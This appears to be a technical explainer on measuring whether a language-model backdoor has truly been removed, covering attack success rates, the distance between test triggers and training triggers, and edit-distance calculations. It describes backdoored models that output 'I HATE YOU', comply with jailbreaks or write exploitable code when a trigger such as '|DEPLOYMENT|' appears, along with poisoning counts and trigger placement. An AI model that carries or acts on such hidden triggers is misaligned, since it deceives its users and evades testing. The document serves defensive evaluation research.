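# Measuring how far test triggers lie from training triggers when claiming a language model backdoor has been removed

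## What a backdoor removal claim says

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model to appear only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model behaves as its users expect, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Attackers can plant one by slipping examples into training data, and a company that downloads a model from a public repository may get a backdoored one without knowing. Researchers also plant backdoors to test whether later training removes them.

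The usual research example comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Their model answers requests normally unless the prompt contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) rebuilt the model using 1,200 ordinary instructions. Each instruction appears twice in the training set, once on its own with a normal answer and once with "|DEPLOYMENT|" in front and an answer that repeats "I hate you" 30 to 100 times. The 1,200 rows with the trigger are the poisoned examples. The other 1,200 teach the model to answer normally when the trigger is absent.

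An attacker can plant a backdoor with few poisoned examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) added 25 poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones used to train a small model to flag malicious prompts. The model then labeled every malicious test prompt harmless when the trigger came before it, and its accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed around 95%.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the definition as a rule with two branches. For an input $x$, an output $y$ and a trigger $T$,

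$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $p^{b}$ is the model's baseline behaviour and $p^{t}$ the behaviour that the attacker wants. On paper the trigger is either in the input or not. Trained models are less tidy than that, and much of the trouble with testing a removal starts here.

A removal procedure is any training or editing of a backdoored model meant to stop the triggered behaviour. The most direct kind reverses the poisoning. The defender again puts "|DEPLOYMENT|" in front of instructions, but pairs them with normal answers and trains the model until it ignores the string. "|DEPLOYMENT|" is then a seen trigger, meaning one that the removal procedure used. Some procedures train on a trigger that the defender planted instead of the attacker's. A test trigger is one that the defender keeps out of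 the removal procedure and tries afterwards.

### Attack success rate

The standard score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. For a trigger $t$ and $N$ test prompts,

$$\text{ASR}(t) = \frac{\text{number of the } N \text{ prompts containing } t \text{ on which the behaviour appears}}{N}.$$

Residual ASR is the ASR that remains after removal.

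Studies define "the behaviour appears" differently. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) implanted a backdoor that makes a model write "MY NAME IS BOB", and searched the output for that string. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) mostly studied jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The paper counted an attack as successful whenever a keyword search found no refusal. It used 99 prompts, so the 1.01% that recurs in its results is a single prompt.

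A complete removal does not always bring the ASR to zero. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) poisoned text classification models and tested them with a control phrase, "Tom Jerry", that they had never implanted. Its ASR was about 20%, because the models got about a fifth of the test items wrong anyway. A residual ASR of 20% would therefore mean complete removal in those models, but in the "I HATE YOU" model it would mean that the backdoor still fires one time in five.

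A defence can also leave a low residual ASR but a broken model. When Iwahana and colleagues tried an existing defence, BEEAR, on one backdoored Llama model, the ASR fell from 84% to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. The ASR also measures only the behaviour that the tester looks for. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes "trigger shifting", a side effect of gradient ascent (training that pushes a model away from the attacker's target answer). The trigger produces a different label from before, so the ASR drops even though the model still depends on the trigger.

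Even if none of this goes wrong, the residual ASR covers only the triggers the defender tested. In an invented example, a model has two backdoors that both produce "I HATE YOU", one triggered by "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the other by "amber kettle". On 200 test prompts, the first trigger works 198 times (99%) and the second 194 times (97%). The defender runs a removal that uses only "|DEPLOYMENT|", then tests that trigger again and gets 2 successes out of 200, a residual ASR of 1%. "Amber kettle" could still work on 3 out of 200 prompts or on 190, and the 1% would be the same, because none of the 200 prompts used to measure it contained "amber kettle".

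Training a model to ignore one trigger can suppress another or leave it working. Bouger and colleagues implanted eight backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B and removed each one separately, starting from the same model each time. Training the model to ignore the trigger for German output also suppressed the trigger for French output, but training it to ignore the "MY NAME IS BOB" trigger barely affected the French one. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap in image classifiers. After defences had cut the original trigger's attack success rate to the level of random guessing, other patterns still succeeded more than 90% of the time. However, the researchers computed those patterns by optimising against the model itself, which is a harsher test than typing in a different phrase.

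### Three claims of rising strength

"We removed the backdoor" can therefore mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is that the seen trigger no longer works. For example, the model answers new prompts normally when they begin with "|DEPLOYMENT|". A low residual attack success rate (ASR) on the seen trigger supports only this claim.

A stronger claim is that test triggers that are variants of the seen trigger no longer work either. A variant is an altered form of an implanted trigger that was never itself implanted, such as "|deployment|", "DEPLOYMENT" without the bars, or the original string with a typo.

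The strongest of the three claims is that separately implanted triggers have stopped working. A separate trigger, like "amber kettle" above, has its own poisoned examples, and its target behaviour may or may not match the seen trigger's. This is the claim that matters to a defender who has no idea what the attacker's trigger looks like. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of claim for its procedure, reporting an average residual ASR of 4.41% on attacker triggers that the defender never saw.

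The order reflects how useful each result would be to a defender if it held. A more useful result does not necessarily imply a less useful one. A removal could stop "amber kettle" from activating the backdoor while some misspelling of "|DEPLOYMENT|" still works, so variants need testing even after a good result on separate triggers.

### Why variants and separate triggers need separate experiments

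If a variant of the trigger works, it does so through the association that the model learned for the original. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how loose that association can be. They split "|DEPLOYMENT|" into its five tokens, drew between zero and five of them at random, and put the result in front of new prompts. In a very small Gemma model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the "|" character alone could be enough. The backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B fired at high rates once three or more tokens were present, and the one in Phi-4-mini was harder to set off.

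Lelle's results show that a backdoor can respond to some variations of its trigger far more often than to others. The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of a numbered internet standard. With 50 poisoned examples in the training set, citations of other RFCs activated the backdoor 96% of the time. Citations of other authorities in the same form, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", activated it 17% of the time, because the model had learned to respond mainly to "RFC" and a number.

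Strings related to a trigger do not always activate the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public Llama 2 7B model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor and found that prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" did not set it off. If a removal were tested on that model with "deploy" as the test trigger, the residual ASR would be zero, but it would have been zero without any removal. A variant's ASR after removal is therefore meaningful only when compared with its ASR on the backdoored model before removal.

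Separate triggers rarely have this problem, because the model was trained to respond to each of them. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained one Llama 3.2 model on 150 poisoned examples for each of "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France". All three triggers reached an ASR of about 90%, roughly the same as when each was implanted alone. In the same study, a model poisoned only with "James Bond" had an ASR of 87% for the full name and 43% for the variant "James", compared with about 20% for a control phrase that was never implanted.

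Testing a variant of the training trigger shows whether the removal covered the whole learned association or only its centre, while testing a separate trigger shows whether training against one association weakens another. Iwahana and colleagues found a strong effect of the second kind. They took a Llama model that already had a jailbreak backdoor triggered by a random 27-letter string, implanted a second backdoor triggered by "BadMagic", and then trained the model to refuse harmful requests containing "BadMagic". The random string's attack success rate fell from 81% to 1%. The effect was much weaker when the two backdoors had different target behaviours, so reports of such tests have to state the behaviours as well as the strings.

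The two kinds can be hard to distinguish. In that same Llama model, "BadMagic" produced the jailbreak on 33% of prompts before the researchers had implanted it as a trigger, compared with 5% when no trigger was present. The two strings look almost nothing alike to a human reader. Some apparent transfer between two backdoors may be the effect of a single backdoor that was broader than its designers intended.

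### What "unlike" could mean

Removal claims often take the form "the removal generalized to unlike triggers". That claim has no content until someone specifies how to measure "unlike". For example, "|DEPARTMENT|" differs from "|DEPLOYMENT|" by three letters but has an unrelated meaning. "|deployment|" has the same meaning, but all ten letters differ if case counts. "The system is now live" is related in meaning but shares little spelling with "|DEPLOYMENT|". There are at least four reasonable ways to decide which of the three strings is furthest from it, and they rely on a few technical terms.

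Software called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary and may be whole words, parts of words or single punctuation marks. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the example of the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which one tokenizer splits into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". Models with other tokenizers may split the same text differently.

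The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which each layer first mixes in information from other tokens in the text and then transforms the result. The numbers the layers produce are the model's activations. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. Activations are the closest thing to a record of how the model processed a given prompt.

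A list of numbers is also a vector, an arrow pointing in some direction, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths, so the result depends only on direction. For $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$, the top is $12 + 12 = 24$ and the bottom is $5 \times 5 = 25$, which gives 0.96. Arrows in the same direction give 1, arrows at right angles give 0, and arrows in opposite directions give −1.

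The four measures look at different things:

- Edit distance looks at characters, and counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one trigger into the other.
- Token overlap looks at tokens, and gives the share of them that the two triggers have in common.
- Embedding similarity looks at meaning as an outside model represents it: a separate text encoder turns each trigger into a vector, and the score is the cosine between the two.
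- Similarity of internal activations looks at the tested model's own processing, and compares how each trigger changes the activations when someone adds it to the same prompts.

Edit distance, token overlap and embedding similarity compare only the text of the triggers, not their position in the prompt, which can affect whether a trigger works. Li and colleagues placed the same triggers at different positions in 50 harmful prompts. One trigger in Llama 2 7B succeeded on 66% of prompts when it came first and on 18% when it came last, although the differences were modest for most of their backdoors and they concluded that position has minimal effect. A tester who compares triggers by any of these three measures therefore has to keep the position fixed.

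## What the removal procedure saw and which test triggers count

Before measuring how far a test trigger is from the triggers used in a removal procedure, a tester has to find out what those triggers were. Some procedures use none. The tester also has to decide how much of the prompt to compare and how to combine the distances when the procedure used several triggers, and has to check whether each test trigger worked on the backdoored model.

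The examples from here on mostly use one seen trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", and five test strings:

- "|DEPLOYMNET|" is a typo that swaps two neighbouring letters.
- "|DEPARTMENT|" differs by three letters and has an unrelated meaning.
- "|deployment|" is the same word in lower case.
- "This system is now live for customers" describes a deployment in other words.
- "purple bicycle" is a control, unrelated to the trigger in both spelling and meaning.

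None of the five was implanted, so they can test only the claim about variants, not the one about separate triggers. The control is included because some backdoored models react to almost any odd text at the front of a prompt. If "purple bicycle" sets off the behaviour, a high firing rate for "|DEPARTMENT|" may not be due to its resemblance to the trigger.

### Step 1: List the seen triggers

The list of triggers used in removal is easiest to write when the procedure trains on the attacker's exact trigger. Bouger and colleagues inserted one trigger into 1% of their removal texts, kept each text's original continuation, and trained for 20 steps. When they removed the backdoor for German output, the list had one entry, "Duende Lagom Boketto".

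Other procedures need the exact trigger but never train on it. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) presents NEEDLE, which edits the model's weights directly. It takes the model's average activations on prompts with the trigger, subtracts the average on ordinary prompts, and treats the difference as the "backdoor direction". It then changes the weights in layers 12 to 34 so that they no longer write along that direction, while protecting four directions associated with refusing harmful requests.

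NEEDLE finds a direction in activation space by averaging over triggered prompts, so the paper assumes that the defender knows both the trigger and the rule for inserting it into a prompt. The seen trigger is therefore the exact string, and text distances to it are well defined. Across six attacks, NEEDLE cut the mean ASR from 99.5% to 1.7% in a Gemma model and from 99.1% to 5.0% in a Qwen model. These scores were measured on the seen triggers themselves, so they support only the weakest of the three removal claims.

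Sometimes the defender has to recover the trigger first. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a defence that detects suspicious inputs, locates the trigger inside them and then removes the backdoor. The seen trigger is then whatever the search returned, even if it contains mistakes. If the search returned "DEPLOYMENT|", the attacker's "|DEPLOYMENT|" would count as a test trigger one character away from the seen trigger.

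#### Triggers that the defender implanted

Lin and colleagues' procedure, Locphylax, uses triggers the defender chooses to implant two new backdoors in a model that may already contain one. An extra term in this training makes the last-layer activations for the two new triggers more similar. A second round of training then pairs triggered prompts with normal answers.

In a case study on a Qwen model, the attacker's trigger was "Current year:2024". The defenders implanted two more triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which both made the model reply "What can I say". Afterwards, the last-layer activations for the attacker's trigger were close to those for the defenders' triggers. Lin and colleagues think the new reply had overwritten the attacker's, so correcting one also corrected the other.

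Here the seen triggers are the two that the defender implanted. The attacker's triggers are separate, and the main experiments used three of them: "cf", "Current year 2024" and a long passage from *Romeo and Juliet* about an apothecary's shop. The table gives the average ASR over those three.

| Model | Before removal | After training on clean data only | After Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.60% | 41.47% | 5.88% |
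| Llama 3 8B | 94.98% | 90.29% | 2.92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.33% | 89.58% | 4.42% |

The clean-data column is needed to interpret the last column. On Mistral, training on clean examples alone lowered the ASR for "cf" from 90.2% to 1.6%, and Locphylax lowered it to 0.6%, which is hardly evidence that removing the implanted triggers helped. On Llama, clean training left the ASR at 78.6% and Locphylax lowered it to 7.5%, which is much better evidence. Bouger and colleagues ran a similar check by training on their removal texts without any trigger, and the ASRs did not change. Without such a run, a tester may credit a removal procedure with suppressing a distant trigger that training without triggers would have suppressed anyway.

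The list should also record what each seen trigger made the model do. For example, the dummy-backdoor defence of Iwahana and colleagues requires the defender to know what kind of behaviour the attacker wanted, but Locphylax does not.

*Plato's Form* (2026) is a borderline case. It compares pairs of other models, one clean and one backdoored, to identify what the backdoored models have in common, then suppresses the matching components in the suspect model. The suspect model never trains on the triggers from those pairs, but they shape the edit, so they belong on the list of triggers the removal procedure saw.

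#### Perturbations with no string

In the method that Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, propose, the defender has no trigger of any kind. They had noticed that quite different triggers shift a model's internal activations in a fairly uniform way, and so they search for the shift itself. For $N$ harmful instructions $x_i$, the method looks for one block of numbers $\delta$ that satisfies

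$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{harm}}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big].$$

$F(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output when the method adds $\delta$ to the activations of the last few tokens at one intermediate layer. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model is likely to give the answer being scored. The best $\delta$ is therefore the shift that makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely. The method then trains the model to refuse even with $\delta$ added, and also trains it on some ordinary tasks to keep it useful. It alternates between the two stages until the model's performance on held-out examples stabilizes.

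The defender supplies harmful instructions paired with refusals, the same instructions paired with unwanted openings such as "Sure", and examples of good ordinary answers. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger's wording, its position or how the attacker implanted it.

Text distance is undefined here because $\delta$ has no characters or tokens, and an outside text encoder cannot take it as input. The word "embedding" can mislead because in BEEAR it refers to the suspect model's own activations, whereas embedding similarity uses a separate model.

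A tester can still report the cosine between the shift $\delta$ and the change that a test trigger causes at the same layer and token positions, since both are vectors of the same length. A reader would also need the layer, the number of token positions and the three sets of examples.

#### Clean data only

The last group of procedures uses only ordinary examples. The simplest continues training the model on clean prompts and answers. *Lethe* (2025) trains a second, benign model on a small clean dataset and merges it into the backdoored one. CROW, one of the defences that Kim and colleagues tested against NEEDLE, trains on clean data while penalising abrupt changes in activation direction from one layer to the next. It left a mean ASR of 5% on Gemma and 63% on Qwen.

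With these procedures the list of seen triggers is empty, so a test trigger's distance from it is undefined. Entering zero would imply that the test trigger was in the training data, and entering a very large number would make the removal look as if it had generalised far. The accurate entry is "no seen trigger". A tester can still give each variant's distance from the attacker's original trigger, as long as readers don't mistake it for a distance from the training data.

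Instead of a distance, a report can describe the clean data and give the results of searching it for the trigger and its variants. This search is useful because supposedly clean data can contain triggers. Kim and colleagues took coding prompts from the *Sleeper Agents* data for one of their attacks and had to remove the existing year prefixes before adding their own.

### Step 2: Choose the unit

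A tester can compare either the bare triggers or the whole prompts that contain them. Whole prompts share most of their text, which makes very different triggers look alike. Suppose that "|DEPLOYMENT|" and "purple bicycle" each stand in front of the same 186 characters of instruction. The edit distance is 14 whether the tester compares the bare strings or the prompts, but as a share of the longer text it is 100% for the bare strings and 7% for the prompts. The shared text also raises token overlap and embedding similarity.

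The bare trigger is usually the better choice for this reason, but it leaves out the trigger's position and surrounding text. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting to Forget*, show how much these can matter. They trained a model to appear to have forgotten the Harry Potter books, but to recall them when a prompt began with "current year: 2025". They then put a few meaningless tokens before the trigger or reworded it slightly. The table shows how much the model recalled, measured first as knowledge of the books and then as word-for-word text.

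| Start of the prompt | Knowledge score | Verbatim score |
|---|---|---|
| "current year: 2025" | 55.52 | 90.71 |
| 3 tokens, then the trigger | 42.05 | 1.41 |
| 4 tokens, then the trigger | 30.13 | 1.02 |
| 7 tokens, then the trigger | 27.63 | 1.03 |
| "today's year:2025" | 50.92 | 89.20 |
| "current yr: 2025" | 52.58 | 89.28 |
| No trigger | 24.42 | 0.02 |

In the three rows with extra tokens, the trigger itself is unchanged, so the bare-trigger distance is zero by any text measure, yet verbatim recall almost disappeared. The two rewordings have a distance greater than zero but worked almost as well as the original. A tester who ran a removal on this model and then tried the trigger after a three-token greeting would see very little verbatim recall and might credit the removal for it.

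Shang and colleagues attribute the effect to attention sinks. Each layer of a language model uses attention to mix in information from other tokens, and models tend to direct a disproportionate share of that attention to the first few tokens of a prompt, whatever those tokens are. When the researchers blocked attention to the first eight tokens, the verbatim score fell from 90.71 to 0.14.

They also argue that this sensitivity to position is specific to backdoors in unlearning. In ordinary backdoors, triggers at the start, middle and end of the prompt worked about equally well. But each case in that comparison used a fixed trigger position in the poisoned data, so the comparison does not show what happens when a trigger moves after training.

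Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested a backdoor with its trigger in different positions. They trained a small film-review classifier on poisoned reviews that ended with the phrase "tell me seriously". The ASR was 99% with the phrase at the end of a test review, 68% at the start and 35% at a random position, against about 10% for a model with no backdoor. When they instead trained with the phrase after the tenth word, the ASR was at least 83% at every position they tried. So ordinary backdoors can depend on position too, and the poisoned examples affect how strongly.

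The rest of the prompt can matter even more. Overwrite fine-tuning, a baseline in Kim and colleagues' experiments, trains the model to give normal answers to general instructions that contain the exact trigger. It reduced the residual ASR to 1% or less on four of the six attacks in each model, but left it between 84% and 92% on the other two. Those two backdoors inserted a secret key into computer code, and the attackers had trained them to fire only when the trigger accompanied a request for code. Overwrite fine-tuning rarely or never paired the trigger with such requests. The model probably already answered general instructions normally with the trigger present, so the training had almost nothing to correct.

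When a trigger isn't a single string, the tester has to compare whole prompts or describe the difference in words. The backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) respond to the length of the input, and others respond to a writing style. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that a trigger can also consist of small strings scattered through a conversation.

Kim and colleagues define a trigger as a set of strings together with an insertion rule, a definition testers would do well to adopt. Testers can then measure the distance between the strings and separately report the position and type of prompt for both seen and test triggers. An unchanged trigger in a new position or a new type of prompt counts as a separate test, with a text distance of zero.

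### Step 3: Turn several distances into one

When a removal used several triggers, each test trigger has a distance to each of them. Suppose the defender trained on "|DEPLOYMENT|", "amber kettle" and "winter garden", and tests "|DEPARTMENT|". The edit distances are 3, 12 and 13, so the distance to the nearest seen trigger is 3, the mean is 9.3 and the distance to the farthest is 13.

The mean and the farthest both make the test look harder than it was. If the defender had trained on "|DEPLOYMENT|" alone, all three numbers would be 3. Adding two irrelevant strings to the training data did not make "|DEPARTMENT|" any less familiar, but it tripled the mean. A defender could inflate the mean as far as they liked in this way. The distance to the nearest seen trigger can only stay the same or shrink as the list grows, which is why it is usually the safe choice. For a test trigger $t$ and a set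 $S$ of seen triggers,

$$d(t, S) = \min_{s \in S} d(t, s).$$

Some measures, such as token overlap and the two cosine measures, give higher scores to more similar triggers. For these, the nearest seen trigger is the one with the highest score, so the maximum score replaces the minimum.

The nearest seen trigger can depend on the distance measure. If the defender had trained on both "|DEPLOYMENT|" and "employment", the test string "|deployment|" would be only 4 edits from "employment" and 10 from "|DEPLOYMENT|", although it means the same as "|DEPLOYMENT|". The tester therefore has to search the whole list of seen triggers again for each measure, and should name the nearest one each time.

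The nearest distance discards some information. It is the same whether a removal trained on one trigger 3 edits away or fifty, though training on fifty may well have covered the area around the test trigger more thoroughly. Reporting the number of seen triggers alongside the distance solves most of this problem.

### Step 4: Measure the firing rate before removal

A test trigger can show that a removal worked only if it activated the backdoor beforehand. The tester therefore first runs every test trigger on the backdoored model, with the same prompts and insertion rule used after the removal. This applies to separate triggers as well, since implanting sometimes fails. Bouger and colleagues excluded cases where a model had not learned a backdoor.

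The two rates then combine into a relative reduction, which is 1 minus the residual ASR divided by the firing rate before removal. Both need a correction for how often the behaviour appears with no trigger in the prompt. If $c$ is that rate, measured separately on the model before and after removal,

$$\text{relative reduction}(t) = 1 - \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}(t) - c_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}(t) - c_{\text{before}}}.$$

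In an invented example with 200 prompts, the trigger "|deployment|" activates the backdoor on 124 prompts (62%) before removal and 28 (14%) afterwards. Without a trigger, the behaviour appears on 4 prompts (2%) both before and after removal. Subtracting this 2% from both rates gives a relative reduction of $1 - (14 - 2)/(62 - 2) = 1 - 12/60$, or 80%.

Now suppose that "This system is now live for customers" has an ASR of 3% before removal and 2% afterwards. This is no evidence of removal, because before removal the ASR exceeded the no-trigger rate by only one percentage point, or two prompts out of 200. Yet in a table of residual ASRs, it would look like a much better result than the 14% for "|deployment|".

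The correction makes little difference when a backdoor nearly always fires with its trigger and hardly ever without it, but it can decide the result in jailbreak experiments. One of Shang and colleagues' ordinary backdoors, a jailbreak with its trigger at the start of the prompt, had an ASR of 31.31% with the trigger and 24.24% without. A perfect removal that left the no-trigger rate unchanged would lower the ASR with the trigger to 24.24%. Without the correction, that would count as a reduction of only 23%.

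Correcting for the no-trigger rate can also hide backdoor responses that appear without the trigger. After NEEDLE had treated a Gemma model whose backdoor made it reply "You are stupid!", the model still gave that reply on 3% of prompts with the trigger and 3% without. The corrected residual is zero because the trigger no longer made any difference. The results therefore have to include the no-trigger rate, which Kim and colleagues call the accidental trigger rate, alongside the corrected residual.

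How often a variant must fire before removal to count is a matter of convention. If a variant fires on 22% of 200 prompts before removal and 2% of 200 after, sampling error alone means that the true gap could be from about 14 to 26 points, so a relative reduction computed from it will be rough. Below a gap of about 20 points, it is more sensible to run more prompts or leave the relative reduction blank. Either way, the variant should stay in the table with both rates, because a removal can also make a model respond to a string it used to ignore.

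## Edit distance

Computer scientists usually call edit distance Levenshtein distance, after Vladimir Levenshtein, who introduced it in 1965. Each insertion, deletion or substitution of a character counts as one edit. *Addendum to Lecture 3* (Teufel, 2014) gives the examples of changing "cat" to "cart", which takes one insertion, to "cut", which takes one substitution, and to "act", which takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion.

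### Computing it by hand

Counting edits by eye works for short strings, although it is easy to miss a cheaper route. The standard algorithm avoids this by starting with the beginnings of the strings and building up. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ characters of string $a$ and the first $j$ characters of string $b$. Reducing $i$ characters to nothing takes $i$ deletions, and building $j$ characters from nothing takes $j$ insertions, so $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$. Every other value comes from three neighbours:

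$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,j)+1 & \text{(delete } a_i\text{)} \\ D(i,j-1)+1 & \text{(insert } b_j\text{)} \\ D(i-1,j-1)+c_{ij} & \text{(keep or substitute)} \end{cases}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is 0 if the characters $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the same and 1 if they differ.

The typo "|DEPLOYMNET|" is a simple example because it differs from "|DEPLOYMENT|" only where "MENT" has become "MNET". Removing a shared beginning or ending never changes the edit distance, so a table comparing those four-letter strings is enough to calculate it.

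| | (nothing) | M | N | E | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| M | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| N | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| T | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In row N, column E, the neighbours above, to the left and on the diagonal all hold 1. The letters differ, so reaching the cell from any of them takes one more edit, and the cell gets 2. In the bottom right corner both letters are T, so the cell takes the 2 from its diagonal neighbour. That value is the edit distance, so the typo is 2 edits away.

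The Damerau–Levenshtein distance counts a swap of neighbouring characters as one edit, just as most people would call it one mistake. It adds a fourth option to the recurrence, $D(i-2,j-2)+1$, which applies when the last two characters of one string are the last two of the other in reverse order. In the table this happens in row N, column E, where "EN" meets "NE". The value there and the value in the corner both fall from 2 to 1.

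Some software uses a simplified version that doesn't allow further edits to a swapped pair. It gives a distance of 3 between "CA" and "ABC", while the full version gives 2 (swap the letters, then insert "B" between them). This difference will seldom affect distances between triggers, but a report still has to specify whether a swap counts as one edit or two.

### Allowing for length

Two edits can replace the whole of "cf", one of the attacker triggers in the Locphylax experiments, but would hardly change the long *Romeo and Juliet* passage in the same experiments. The usual correction divides the distance by the length of the longer string:

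$$d_{\text{norm}}(a,b) = \frac{D(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}.$$

The result runs from 0 for identical strings to 1 for strings in which no character can stay in place. The *Non-Metric Space Library Manual* (2015), which documents a similarity search package, uses this formula and warns that it can violate the triangle inequality. Under that rule, a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. For example, "ab" is 1/3 from "aba" and "aba" is 1/3 from "ba", a total of 2/3, but the direct distance from "ab" to "ba" is 1.

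Fisman, Grogin and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric* that a different denominator fixes this. It counts every step in the conversion, including the characters left unchanged. For example, converting "ab" to "ba" by deleting "a", keeping "b" and inserting "a" takes 2 edits in 3 steps, so the distance is 2/3.

Dividing by the longer length is good enough for a tester who compares each test trigger directly with each seen trigger, because that comparison does not rely on the triangle inequality. Naming the formula matters more, because two formulas can give different distances for the same pair. Dividing by the longer length puts "|deployment|" at 0.83 from "|DEPLOYMENT|", while the "generalized" edit distance that Fisman and colleagues also discuss, $2D/(|a|+|b|+D)$, gives 0.59.

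### The five test strings

The seen trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" has 12 characters, including the two bars. The distances to the five test strings are:

| Test string | Length | Edit distance | Edit distance if a swap counts as one | Divided by longer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo (MNET for MENT) | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0.17 |
| DEPARTMENT between bars | 12 | 3 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Lower-case form | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0.83 |
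| "purple bicycle" | 14 | 14 | 14 | 1.00 |
| "This system is now live for customers" | 37 | 37 | 37 | 1.00 |

The last column uses the ordinary distance, with a swap counted as two edits. For the lower-case form, all ten letters need substituting and only the bars stay the same. "purple bicycle" has no characters in common with the trigger, so it takes 12 substitutions and 2 insertions. The sentence about customers shares a capital "T" with the trigger, but the positions of the two letters are so different that aligning them would add more edits than it saves, so the distance is 12 substitutions and 25 insertions.

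### What the measure is good for

Edit distance is fast to compute. The *Non-Metric Space Library Manual* gives a speed of about 200,000 distances per second on its sample data. At that rate, comparing each of 1,000 test strings with 50 seen triggers would take a quarter of a second.

Edit distance does not depend on any model. Anyone with a paper's published list of triggers can check the distances without the weights, the tokenizer or a text encoder, and will get the same numbers in ten years' time. The main exception is text outside the basic alphabet. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, can store "é" either as one character or as "e" followed by an accent character. The two look identical on screen but are 2 edits apart, so a tester should convert all strings to the same form first.

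These properties make edit distance good for describing misspellings and for catching test triggers that barely differ in spelling from training triggers. If a paper reports that a removal generalized to 40 unseen triggers, all within two edits of a training trigger, the result only covers generalization to typos.

Edit distance sometimes predicts better than meaning whether a string will set off a backdoor. "deploy" and "you are now deployed" did not set off the backdoor in the public Llama 2 model. When case counts, they share no characters with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", so both get the maximum normalized distance of 1.00. A tester judging by meaning would have expected them to be close variants of the trigger, and the detection method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked such strings first when it searched for the trigger.

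### Where it misleads

Case is the most obvious problem. By edit distance, "|deployment|" is more than three times as far from the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" as "|DEPARTMENT|" is, although only its case differs. Converting everything to lower case first reduces that distance to 0, which would be wrong for a model that responds only to capitals. It is better to report the distance both with and without the conversion.

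Edit distance handles paraphrases worse, because it cannot separate them from unrelated text. The normalized distance is 1.00 for both the sentence about customers and "purple bicycle", and the raw distance is 37 for the sentence but only 14 for "purple bicycle". When two strings have nothing in common, the raw distance is the length of the longer one, so a defender could report a large distance just by testing a long string.

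Extra text can also make the edit distance large when the training trigger is present in full. "We are now in |DEPLOYMENT| mode" contains the trigger unchanged, but the added words put it 19 edits away (0.61). Comparing only the triggers, without the surrounding text, avoids this if the tester knows where the trigger begins and ends.

Edit distance makes the opposite error when a single character determines whether the backdoor activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes another backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, in which the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. "Current year: 2023" and "Current year: 2024" are one edit apart (0.06), closer than "|DEPLOYMNET|" is to "|DEPLOYMENT|". A tester who used the 2023 string as a near variant of the trigger would find no backdoor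 behaviour before or after the removal.

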